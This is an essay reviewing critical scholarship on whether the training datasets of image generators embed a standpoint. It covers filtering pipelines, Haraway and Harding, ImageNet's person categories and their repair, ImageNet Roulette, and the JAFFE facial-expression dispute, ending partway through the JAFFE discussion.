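# Do the Training Datasets of Image Generators Embed a Standpoint? The Critical Literature and Its Evidence

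## What it would mean for a training dataset to have a standpoint

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney made such models widely known in 2022. These models learn from training datasets, which consist mostly of images paired with text. The largest datasets hold billions of pairs, and their makers have often presented them as covering the visual world in general.

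Critics from sociology, art history, media studies and computer science dispute this. They argue that people took the photographs, described them and decided which were good enough to keep, and that these decisions add up to a particular view of the world, which may carry over into the generated images. They often call that view a standpoint. The word has a narrower meaning in feminist philosophy than in everyday speech, and part of the dispute over datasets depends on which meaning a critic has in mind.

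### How a text-to-image model is made

People who build a training dataset first choose where to collect images. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a technical report from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, describes a pool of billions of images from professional photography platforms, web crawls and in-house collections. The platforms hold images that photographers hoped to show or sell, and the crawls hold what people with access to a website chose to post.

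Filtering often removes more than half of the collected images. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the makers of HunyuanImage 3.0 began with over 10 billion images and kept fewer than half. Some filters only remove broken files and duplicates, but others reflect a judgment about what a picture should look like. The pipeline in *Mage-Flow* (2026), which ends with about 1.3 billion pairs, drops images that are blurry, unnaturally saturated or close to monochrome. The rule against near-monochrome images has an obvious technical purpose, but it would also remove black-and-white photographs, including most of the photographic record from before colour film.

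To filter by meaning, engineers mostly use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its successors. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the other turns a text $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. The CLIP score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

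OpenAI trained both networks together on image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs contains $N$ true matches and $N^2-N$ false ones, and training raises the scores of the true matches and lowers those of the false ones. CLIP therefore learns to place pictures of dogs near the kind of text that accompanied such pictures online. A high CLIP score means that a text resembles what people wrote beside similar images in CLIP's own training data, which often suggests that the text is accurate but doesn't guarantee it.

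The same arithmetic can rank images by any quality that can be put into a phrase. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses CLIP-type models from Google and Meta to compare each image with English phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph". It keeps images that have an aesthetic probability above 0.05 and pass a separate watermark test, which leaves about 40 million. The aesthetic threshold is low, but someone still chose it and wrote the phrases in English.

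Every surviving image needs a text. Web datasets used the alt text, the description attached to an image in a web page's code. Current teams replace much of it. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) uses a CLIP score to decide whether to keep the alt text, with thresholds that the team calibrated against a hand-labelled sample. *SeFi-Image* (SeFi Team, 2026) went further and used a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to rewrite the captions of all 450 million of its main training images. The team told the model to aim for accuracy, objectivity and "selective thoroughness", and to avoid subjective language. People choose what deserves mention, in which languages (here Chinese and English) and at what length. SeFi-Image's training used long captions four times as often as short ones.

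The captions then have to be converted into numbers. *WaiT for the Signal* does this with a text encoder, a language model that was trained earlier on other text and stays frozen while the image model learns. Captions are cut off after 128 tokens (word pieces). Whoever chooses the encoder largely determines which languages and distinctions of wording can affect the picture.

Training itself looks like the least human part. In its basic form, of which SeFi-Image uses a two-part version, the procedure mixes an image $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$ to give $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\,z_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network receives the mixture and the encoded caption $c$ and predicts the direction from noise to image. Training lowers the average squared error

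$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t,t,c)-(z_1-z_0)\rVert^2$$

and that average runs over the dataset and nothing else. It follows that an ideally trained model would draw pictures in the proportions in which the dataset holds them. If nine in ten images captioned "a house" show a pitched roof, nine in ten of its houses would have one too. A skew in the outputs that exceeds the skew in the data, known as bias amplification, needs a further cause: imperfect learning, the way the program samples a picture, or later training. People intervene here as well, by setting the mixture. The JoyAI-Image team rebalances its data against a large taxonomy of concepts, though only in the highest-resolution stage of pre-training.

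The last stage is fine-tuning on selected images. The SeFi Team used about 650,000, compared with 450 million earlier. Each image had to have strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject, and the team rejected watermarks, gore, pornography and "politically sensitive content". *Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents an open dataset for this stage, calls aesthetic quality "difficult to formalize". Its makers therefore started with sources where people had already chosen images by taste, but then filtered those images by a single automatic score and kept 168,424.

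The teams' choices are less independent than the number of teams suggests. Five of these pipelines, including *LLaDA-Image* (2026), write captions with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and LLaDA-Image also uses a Qwen model to check the captions against the images. LLaDA-Image and JoyAI-Image both use an aesthetic scorer called ArtiMuse with a cut-off at 60. The SeFi Team mixes the Fine-T2I dataset into a middle stage of training, so another group's idea of a good photograph influences its model.

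### Haraway and the god trick

Critics of datasets often borrow a phrase from the historian of science Donna Haraway. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), she argued against both the picture of science as a view without a viewer and a strong social constructionism in which every knowledge claim is only a move in a power game. Constructionism had tempted many feminists, including Haraway, but she came to think it left them nothing to say about the real world. She wanted to hold that all knowledge has a history and a location, and also that some accounts of the world are more faithful than others.

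Haraway used vision as her metaphor and called the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere" the "god trick". One of her examples was the centenary volume of the National Geographic Society, with its full-colour pictures of planets and of T cells defending the body. Readers took these pictures as direct records of what was there, although spacecraft signals, electron microscopes and colour enhancement had produced them. She argued that every eye and every instrument organizes the world in its own active and partial way. She did not think this made the pictures false. In her view, knowledge becomes objective when its makers say where it comes from, so that others can hold them to account. Her 1988 list of visualizing technologies already included graphics systems linked to artificial intelligence.

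Since every dataset is partial on this view, the complaint is that nobody can tell whose partiality it is. Haraway rejects two easy responses. The first is relativism, the idea that each dataset is one view among equals, which she considers another god trick because it claims to be everywhere equally. The second is to build a more complete whole by "summing and subsuming parts". Adding photographs from forty more countries would make a dataset broader without revealing who added them and by what rule. By her test, a narrow collection with a clear account of its makers and purpose could be more objective than a vast one without such an account.

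### Harding, and the objection that a dataset has only a perspective

The philosopher Sandra Harding developed the related idea of standpoint theory, which descends from Hegel's account of master and slave and from the Marxist "standpoint of the proletariat". In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she argues that in a society divided by class, race or gender, the activities of those at the top limit what they can understand about it. She concludes that research should take its questions from the lives of people at the bottom, though the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in what policymakers do. Her example, from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, is that women's work caring for bodies and houses frees men for abstract thought, and the better women do this work, the more those men see it as natural rather than as labour.

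Harding also argues that repeating an experiment with different observers exposes the values on which they differ, so those can be removed, but leaves in place the values they all share. Agreement between annotators, the people who label images, has the same limit, and so does using a Qwen model to check captions written by a Qwen model. The check can catch an invented object but is poorly suited to catching an assumption shared by writer and checker. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", is to study the researchers and their community as rigorously as the thing they research.

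Her theory also creates a problem for the claim that a dataset has a standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes Harding's view that a standpoint "is an achievement", whereas anyone can have a perspective by opening their eyes. It illustrates social location with Terri Elliot's example of two people approaching a building. One walks up and sees the entrance, while the other arrives in a wheelchair and sees a stack of stairs with no ramp. Both have perspectives, but a standpoint would also require reflection and political struggle, together with others, over why people build entrances like that. Being born into a group is neither enough nor strictly required. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, and feminists are "made, not born". In computer science, *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) likewise warns against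 equating a standpoint with the perspective that comes with belonging to a demographic group.

In Harding's theory, a standpoint is an advantage, and having one requires reflecting on one's position. A dataset does not reflect, so in the strict sense it has no standpoint, and critics who use the word for a defect have its meaning nearly backwards. If anyone here has a standpoint, it is the critic who starts from the lives of people whom a category misdescribes.

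The objection is correct, but it weakens the critics' case less than it may seem to. Harding herself holds that all thought bears the fingerprints of the community that produced it, whether or not anyone has achieved a standpoint. A critic who gives up the word "standpoint" can still claim that a dataset records a socially located way of seeing and naming things, and that claim needs the same evidence as before. But the critic can no longer infer from a dataset's partiality that a differently partial one would be more accurate. That takes a separate argument about what people in a given position are able to notice.

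If a dataset has a standpoint, the remedies also change. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) draws on standpoint theory to argue that homogenization not only loses some valuable perspectives but also excludes the standpoints that criticism depends on. Including those standpoints would require giving people who have developed them a say over the categories and filters, because more varied photographs would not bring them in.

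An annotation process could at least record where its judgments come from. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, name the parts of their background that felt relevant, highlight the wording that swayed them and explain the link. The workers gave reasoning that would not appear in a table of ages and genders. However, the task involved text, not images, and each worker reflected alone for about half an hour, well short of the collective struggle Harding describes. The researchers also dropped two people who answered in Spanish because they could not interpret the answers reliably.

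Philosophers have not settled the strict meaning of "standpoint" either. *Why Standpoint Matters* recounts disputes over whether standpoint theory is a theory of knowledge or a method for social research. Most criticism of datasets needs only the weaker sense, which itself covers several different things.

### Three senses that critics mix

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, quote Davis's line "A dataset is a worldview". The passage goes on to mention the worldview of the labellers, the demographics of the crowdwork platform that supplied them, the built-in taxonomies and the motives of the corporations behind those taxonomies. A dataset could reflect any one of these without reflecting the others.

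The simplest sense in which a dataset could have a standpoint is a statistical skew in its content. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reports that images in object recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries. But skew is relative to a chosen baseline. A dataset can match the web and misrepresent the world's population, or the reverse.

Balancing a dataset's content does not remove the assumptions built into its categories and procedures. Paullada and colleagues discuss work that tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A dataset for this task could hold equal numbers of people from every country and would still rest on the assumption that orientation shows in a face. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examined the best-known case and found that the model had learned to detect stereotypical grooming and self-expression.

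The third sense, a view tied to a social position, is closest to Haraway and Harding. To return to Elliot's building, a dataset might contain a thousand photographs of flights of steps captioned "entrance". Each caption is accurate, and the buildings might be a fair sample, but calling the steps an entrance reflects the position of people who can climb them. To show that a dataset has a standpoint in this sense, a critic has to show that people in other social positions would have made it differently, which is much harder than counting its contents.

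A dataset doesn't necessarily hold the view of the people who labelled it. Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews. The Buenos Aires office employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. But clients set the categories, and the workers largely treated them as given. The social position of the people who wrote the instructions mattered most. Two companies are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because their traditional hierarchies would make orders easier to trace. The finding is still enough to show that knowing who labelled a dataset doesn't establish whose view it holds.

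### Four claims to universality

A universality claim is a stated or implied claim that something about a dataset holds for everyone. Dataset makers repeatedly make four versions of it.

The coverage claim is that the dataset contains the whole visual world. Its proponents often cite the dataset's size instead of arguing for the claim, and Paullada and colleagues describe enormous scale as "mythologized" as a route to generality and objectivity. The JoyAI-Image team offers better support by using a taxonomy of concepts to correct for rare ones. But this only measures coverage of the taxonomy, so it cannot detect that a concept is missing from the dataset if the taxonomy omits it too.

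The category claim is that a dataset's concepts apply everywhere. SeFi-Image's filter gives each image a political-sensitivity score from 1 to 5. These scores make sense only relative to a particular country's politics at a particular time, but the filter assigns them as if sensitivity were a property of the image itself, like sharpness.

According to the viewer claim, anyone who looked at an image would label it the same way. The SeFi Team also scores images for "captionability", meaning whether the visible content can be described objectively and faithfully, and discards those that score too low. An image of a ritual that insiders and outsiders would describe differently would probably be discarded. If so, the filter makes the viewer claim truer of the remaining images by removing those most likely to contradict it. A milder version of the claim underlies the JoyAI-Image report's figure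 of 90% accuracy for its quality filter, which is measured against "human judgment" as though people judged quality alike.

The taste claim is that quality is the same for everyone. *WaiT for the Signal* gives the plainest example, in which images are kept or removed according to a score for how close they are to a few English phrases about beauty and good lighting.

Engineers could fairly reply that they make no such claims. A cut-off is a tool for building a product that users will like, and *Fine-T2I* acknowledges that automatic scorers behave unpredictably on professional photography. This reply is good for a filter used for one model, but weaker when other teams reuse the filtered dataset without the caveat, or when a company offers the resulting model to users everywhere as a general-purpose tool.

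### Archaeology, genealogy and audit

Critics have used three main methods to test these claims. One is the archaeology of datasets, in which the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined a dataset's overall taxonomy, its individual categories and its labelled images, looking for the assumptions in each. Their best-known subject was the set of categories for people in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. This method can show that a category exists and what a person has to believe to use it, but not how common a problem is, because the critic picks the examples. It also cannot settle what the makers intended, and it depends on the judgment of the critic, who has a standpoint too.

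Emily Denton and colleagues proposed a genealogy of datasets, which traces the sources, motives, institutions and labour behind a collection. This method is the best suited to connecting a view with a social position because it can establish who chose a category and what the alternatives were. Even small decisions can matter. Paullada and colleagues recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet from its published procedure, different thresholds for agreement between annotators produced vastly different datasets. But genealogy depends on records, and the same survey finds that dataset makers often don't fully specify how they annotated the data or made other decisions. Even with good records, showing that a category originated in one place does not prove that it fails elsewhere.

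Fieldwork can partly fill the gap in the records. Miceli and colleagues watched annotators at work, and Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, observed computer vision researchers in their laboratories and followed the making of a benchmark dataset. Observers see decisions before anyone cleans them up for a methods section, but they can study only a few sites.

A dataset audit measures what a dataset or filter contains, favours or removes. Other people can repeat it, and it produces quantities, so it is the natural test for skew and for the coverage claim. Some audits are automatic, while others are manual, such as Pipkin's, which involved watching an entire MIT video dataset over hundreds of hours. However, an auditor has to count in categories, and an audit that sorts faces by gender or photographs by country takes those categories as given, as the dataset's makers did. Audits also do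 not explain why a dataset contains more of one thing than another.

None of the three, applied to a dataset alone, can show that the dataset's view reaches the generated images. Showing that requires comparing a model's images with its training data, which many companies do not release.

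## ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet was the main case in Crawford and Paglen's archaeology. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford first presented it in 2009 for training and testing programs that recognize objects. Fei-Fei Li, one of its creators, said the idea was to "map out the entire world of objects". It grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,833 (2,832 by the creators' count) fall under "person". Text-to-image models learn from captions, not from category labels like these, but the argument over ImageNet is unusually well documented because its creators answered the critics with data.

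### From dictionary to labels

ImageNet's makers took its categories from WordNet, an English word database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into synsets, sets of synonyms that stand for one concept, and links them by the relation "is a", as in "a coffee table is a table". ImageNet's makers set out to illustrate every noun. They queried search engines for each synset in several languages and paid crowd workers to pick the matching images. Translating the queries widened the pool of images, but the list of concepts still came from English.

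A dictionary has good reason to include insults, since it records how people talk, and listing a slur doesn't apply it to anyone. In ImageNet, the same entry became a label on photographs of real people who had not agreed to be included. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which Li and others from the ImageNet team co-wrote, reports that ImageNet's makers removed every synset that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". Many slurs stayed in because WordNet's editors had not marked them.

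### One label, three layers

Crawford and Paglen argue in *Excavating AI* (2019) that politics enters a dataset at all three layers: the taxonomy, the classes and the labelled images. One of their examples is a photograph of a child wearing sunglasses, which ImageNet labels "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

ImageNet's tree has nine top branches: plant, geologic formation, natural object, sport, artifact, fungus, person, animal and miscellaneous. "Loser" is under "person", which makes a loser a kind of person, just as a chair is a kind of furniture. A category's position in the tree can be a judgment, whatever photographs the category contains. Crawford and Paglen found an old term for intersex people under Person > Sensualist > Bisexual, which wrongly classifies being intersex as a kind of bisexuality.

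At the level of the class, the synset groups its four expressions as names for one thing and gives that thing the same standing as "trumpeter". Crawford and Paglen borrow the linguist George Lakoff's idea that "apple" is a more "nouny" noun than "light", and "light" more so than "health". ImageNet cannot record such differences. To use the class, a person has to believe that being a loser is a property people have, like playing the trumpet, when it is a judgment someone makes about them.

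At the level of the image, somebody had to look at this child and agree that the label fit. The mistake is most obvious here, but also easiest to explain away. Search engines at the time matched queries mostly to captions and tags, so a joking caption could have brought the picture up, and a few hurried workers could have approved it. Deleting the photograph would still leave the class in place, and a photograph of some other child would have to illustrate it.

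### The argument, premise by premise

Crawford and Paglen attribute several assumptions to people who build datasets in this way:

1. Concepts such as "corn", "gender" and "loser" exist, and they are fixed, universal and internally consistent.
2. Images correspond to those concepts in a fixed and universal way, and the ties between a picture, the thing in it and its label are self-evident and measurable.
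3. All instances of a concept share an essence that is visible, so statistical methods can find it in a large enough set of labelled pictures.
4. Concrete nouns are all alike in this respect, and many abstract ones, such as "happiness", are visible too.

They reject these assumptions and conclude that training data has no neutral or apolitical vantage point, so they think deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones cannot repair a dataset.

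ImageNet's makers could reply that they never needed the third assumption. A classifier only has to find some regularity that separates the pictures under one label from the rest, even one unrelated to the concept. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this. They trained a standard network on 700 pictures of each of 143 person categories and tested it on 200 more of each. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The network was right 63.8% of the time on categories that people find easy to picture and 53.0% of the time on those they don't. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search results were heavily skewed towards ancient artifacts, some with no person in the picture. A model can therefore do well on a label that has no visible essence, so the engineers need not have believed in such essences, but high accuracy is also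 no evidence that a label makes sense.

### Is it only poor quality control?

The offensive labels might reflect only carelessness, since ImageNet also has many errors in its labels for politically neutral subjects. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a check by researchers and ecologists of 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals, which found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), the class "tiger cat" contains striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many such errors to the labelling procedure. Workers judged whether a single proposed label was valid for an image, without seeing alternatives, so the search engine's mistakes tended to survive. If a worker had seen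 both "child" and "loser" as options, they might well have chosen "child".

ImageNet's makers admitted that their early quality control had failed. According to *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019), published in *Wired*, they attributed the offensive categories to the size of the task, which involved 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate images. The size of the task explains a mislabelled photograph much better than it explains the list of labels, which had fewer than 3,000 entries for people and which a dozen graduate students eventually read through.

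Carelessness can explain only the problems that better checking could have fixed. Someone who reads the list can remove the slurs, and an ecologist can separate the tigers from the tabbies. But no expert can look at the child in sunglasses and determine whether "loser" is correct. A bank could confirm whether someone is a "debtor", but the picture doesn't show it. Nor does a picture show whether someone is an "assistant professor" or an "associate professor", which ImageNet kept as separate visual categories.

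The category "Bahamian" is a harder case because every label in it could be true. Yang and colleagues found that its pictures mostly show people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and annotators agree most readily on those. The 2009 procedure required more agreement for categories that were hard to judge, which would have favoured the costumes even more. The category is better evidence of a view from a particular social position than any of the insults, because people in another position would have made it differently. A Bahamian, for example, would presumably illustrate the word with people in ordinary clothes.

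The polite labels therefore support Crawford and Paglen more than the shocking ones do. The insults mostly show that nobody read the list. "Debtor" and "Bahamian" show that the second and third assumptions fail for many labels about people, however carefully workers apply the labels. The assumptions may still hold for "apple", which Crawford and Paglen call reasonably uncontroversial. Their general conclusion needs the separate argument that whoever creates a category also decides where its boundary runs, a point that *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) makes with reference to the classification scholars Bowker and Star. This is true of apples too, but hardly anyone has a stake in where the boundary of "apple" lies. The argument shows that every taxonomy involves choices, but not that all taxonomies are equally partial or that repairing them is pointless.

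### ImageNet Roulette

Most people who heard of these categories did so through ImageNet Roulette, a web application that Leif Ryge had programmed at Paglen's studio. In September 2019, Twitter users began posting portraits of themselves with its labels. When a user uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces and a neural network gave each one a label. The application then drew a box around each face and printed the label. If it found no face, it labelled the whole scene.

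According to the project's web page, *ImageNet Roulette*, the network was trained only on the pictures and labels in the "person" branch, excluding proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures. Barber reports that 2,395 categories remained. He received the label "psycholinguist" and another meaning a person of no influence. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported that white users often got absurd job titles while people of colour got racist slurs. One user wrote that the application returned only words for being Black, whatever picture he tried.

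Crawford and Paglen called the work a provocation, said that the offensive results were "by design" and claimed that it let the training set "speak for itself". But they chose to train the model only on ImageNet's person categories, so it had to give every photograph one of WordNet's labels for people. Users chose which pictures to upload, and were presumably more likely to post a result that was funny or appalling. The difference between white and Black users may well be real, but measuring it would take a fixed set of comparable portraits and a count of how often each group received a racial label. Crawford and Paglen report no such count. Their demonstration established that a model trained on these labels will apply them to strangers, which was nearly certain given how they built it. It also let people see how they were labelled, as Crawford and Paglen intended.

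Few researchers had used the data in this way. "ImageNet" usually means the subset of 1,000 categories used in an annual image-recognition competition that ended in 2017. Crawford and Paglen write that this subset left out the "person" category, which is true except for three classes: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. According to Barber, the models used in other research and in products were typically trained on this subset. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who had studied ImageNet's biases, told him that bias in widely used models was more likely to come from the people who happen to appear in pictures of objects. A model could learn from such pictures to associate computers with people who are young, white and male, even if no label referred to a person.

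### The ImageNet team's reply

Yang and colleagues began their work in autumn 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August, a month before ImageNet Roulette spread on Twitter. These dates don't support Ruiz's headline, which links the removal of images to the art project. However, the team published its statement five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition in Milan, so the publicity may have affected its timing.

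They put the person categories through two tests. In the first, twelve graduate students from their department, who came from four countries, marked each label as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Sensitive" covered words that could hurt if misapplied, including nationalities, religions and sexual orientations, so "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were rejected along with the slurs. The students had instructions to reject a label if they could think of any reason against it, and every label in their spreadsheet was set to "offensive" by default. They rejected 1,593 labels. Ruiz reports that 438 of these were offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

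The second test measured "imageability", which psycholinguists define as how easily a word arouses a mental image. Crowd workers rated each of the remaining labels from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The team averaged about nine ratings per label and recommended against training on any label that scored below 4.

| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" branch before the tests | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
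| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both tests | 158 | 133,697 |

In March 2021 the team removed the rejected categories from the official download. ImageNet's announcement (2021) puts their number at 2,702, slightly more than the two tests' combined total of 2,674. The competition subset kept all its categories.

The first test was strict enough that it can have missed few slurs, but it relied on a dozen students at one university to decide what might offend anyone. Yang and colleagues accept that offence is subjective and changes over time, and they planned a way for the public to report further labels. They also warn that "safe" means only that a label isn't insulting, not that anyone can or should infer it from a photograph.

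The imageability test was supposed to answer part of that question, but it has a serious flaw, which the team partly acknowledges. People can find a word easy to picture even when a photograph can't show whether it applies. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Cotter", a Scottish farm tenant, scored 1.70 and "peasant" 3.36, probably because fewer workers knew the word "cotter". A shared stereotype also makes a word easy to picture, so a test meant to filter out biased depictions favored words that raters already pictured the same way. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0, and Yang and colleagues call the imagery behind it "highly culturally-biased". To catch careless workers, they included twenty words with a fixed correct answer, and "bride" had to be rated 5. A worker who thought that brides look too different around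 the world to form one image would have been marked wrong, though one such answer among twenty would not have been enough to exclude anyone.

The team then had crowd workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images from 139 of the surviving categories. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, and the categories with a large share mostly followed stereotypes, such as "rapper" at 66.4%. "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama. In response, the team designed a tool that removes images until a category reaches a balance the user chooses. They explain that equal numbers suit some purposes and census proportions suit others. Crawford and Paglen could have cited this in support of their view, since the makers had looked for a correct distribution and found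 that it depends on how the data will be used.

### People outside the "person" branch

Removing categories from ImageNet's person branch did not affect pictures of people filed under other categories. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, audited the competition subset, which the repair had not changed. They ran face-analysis models over its images and found people in 83,436 of them. One model counted 73,746 men, with an average estimated age of 33, and 26,840 women, with an average of about 26. They then used automatic nudity scores to guide a manual search and confirmed 62 images that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts. These images came from five classes: bikini, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirt and brassiere.

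Those are all classes of clothing, so a test of labels for people would not have flagged them. Sixty-two images are a tiny share of more than a million, but they came from a targeted search, so the full number is at least that high. The counts of men and women are weaker evidence. Prabhu and Birhane themselves consider it scientifically flawed to classify gender by appearance, and they warn that the models they used for it are ethically dubious. The models also missed many people. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, cite a later count in which the ImageNet team used a commercial face detector and had people check the results. The team found faces in 17% of the images, well over twice the share in the earlier audit.

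Prabhu and Birhane also found offensive labels in other datasets that took their labels from WordNet, a pattern they call the "WordNet effect". 80 Million Tiny Images, built by researchers at MIT and New York University, had whole classes named after racial slurs. In a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 labels that the ImageNet team had rejected. Separate teams ended up with the same insults, which suggests that the insults came from WordNet. This is also consistent with the teams having been careless, since any of them could have read the list before using it.

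The makers of Tiny Images permanently withdrew it in mid-2020 and asked others to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that relied on WordNet's nouns. They did not attempt a repair like ImageNet's because the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were often too small for a person to make out, and there were too many to guarantee that a manual check had caught everything.

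Prabhu and Birhane also criticise image generators of the time, such as BigGAN and Artbreeder, on grounds of consent. They compare art made with these tools to jewellery made with blood diamonds, which is tainted by its origin however it looks. This objection would hold even if the generated pictures had no skew, so it doesn't help settle whether the view of people embedded in a dataset affects the pictures.

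### What the repair left in place

Luccioni and Crawford examined the 2021 version and found that the labels that had passed the tests included "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation to somebody outside the picture. "President" and "ex-president" were separate categories, and every president shown was American and had since left office. "Legal representative" contained only men in business suits. They also found that 25,593 images from removed categories were still in the dataset because they had a second label. Some of these were harmless, such as "songstress" pictures that remained under "singer", but "cover girl" pictures remained under "G-string" and "lover" pictures under "bosom".

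One of their criticisms rests on a mistake. They write that the twelve students judged whether images were offensive, and they point to graphic childbirth photographs in the "safe" category "birth". The students judged words, and the instructions told them not to worry about what a picture could show. The photographs are still a problem, but they show that this test didn't cover pictures.

Their larger objection is to what they call automated essentialism, assigning people an identity from appearance alone. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". Yang and colleagues had already wondered whether "basketball player" should give way to "person interacting with a basketball". Both sides prefer describing what someone is visibly doing to stating what that person is, so they disagree less here than their language suggests. But such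 rewording would not help with "stranger" or "daughter", and a dataset that followed the rule consistently would lose many of the 158 categories.

The repair has also had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular software library that were trained on versions of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the repaired release, although 20 came out after it did. Another 24 had used the official 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website, and 32 had used Google's copy of that version, which had two extra categories. The survey covers one library and doesn't measure whether the old labels changed what the models do in later tasks, where engineers usually replace the categories with their own. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni maintains that the bias carries over even then, but gives no measurement. She and Crawford also couldn't find out how many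 commercial systems had learned from the removed categories.

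## The JAFFE face images and the dispute over what critics read into them

Before turning to ImageNet, Crawford and Paglen used a much smaller collection, the Japanese Female Facial Expression set (JAFFE), to explain how they read a training dataset. JAFFE consists of 213 black-and-white photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen presented it as a plain example of how assumptions enter a dataset at every layer. Michael Lyons, one of JAFFE's three creators, replied in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) and then almost line by line in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021). He called nearly every statement in their account of JAFFE false.

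### What the makers photographed and measured

Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba planned JAFFE in 1996 and took the photographs at Kyushu University to test a model of how people perceive faces. Kamachi gave volunteers the Japanese words for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear, and asked for three or four poses of each, plus an expressionless face. Each woman faced the camera through a half-reflective plastic sheet, watched her own reflection and triggered the shutter herself. Nobody coached her or gave her a face to copy. The team kept nearly all the pictures, 219 in total, but accidentally left six out of the public release.

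Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba (2020), in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)*, describe the model. They wrote the paper after a 1998 conference, for a journal issue that never appeared. They placed a grid of 34 points on each face. At each point, 18 filters measured how strongly the image resembled stripes of a particular width and direction, roughly as cells in the early visual cortex do. If $R_i(a)$ is the list of responses at point $i$ in picture $a$, the similarity of two pictures is the average of the same cosine that CLIP uses:

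$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{34}\sum_{i=1}^{34}\frac{R_i(a)\cdot R_i(b)}{\lVert R_i(a)\rVert\,\lVert R_i(b)\rVert}$$

To compare the model with human perception, the team had female Japanese students rate pictures on six five-point scales, one for each emotion word. Lyons puts the number of raters at 60. According to the paper, there were two groups of 31, and each group rated about half the pictures, so about 31 people judged any one picture on all six scales. If the model was good, two pictures with similar ratings would also have similar filter responses. The average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for a control that used only the positions of facial features. This comparison did not use the pose that the team had requested for each picture.

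### The charges and the replies

Crawford and Paglen list what they take to be JAFFE's purpose and its "implicit assertions". Lyons answers each one:

| Crawford and Paglen | Lyons |
|---|---|
| JAFFE's purpose is to help machines recognize and label emotions in new images. | The team made it to compare a model with human ratings, and the original study trained no classifier. |
| It assumes a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotional state. | The study was about how observers see posed expressions, and the team made no claim about what the women felt. |
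| It assumes that this relationship is uniform across the women. | Each woman posed several versions of each expression, and no two pictures have identical ratings. |
| It assumes that there are six emotions plus a neutral state. | Nobody on the team ever said that there were only six. |
| It assumes that a neutral face exists. | Observers saw some expression in every "expressionless" pose. |
| Its labels treat a woman mimicking anger as a woman with an angry expression. | The team's documents describe all the expressions as posed. |
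| It is small because it predates the scraping of images from the web. | Scraped photographs would have been useless for the experiment, which needed controlled lighting and poses. |

The documents mostly support Lyons. In a text file that comes with the pictures, the dataset's makers warn that every expression is a mixture of emotions and explain that each label records the expression they asked for. So they had already said that the expressions are performances, which Crawford and Paglen point out as if it undermined the dataset.

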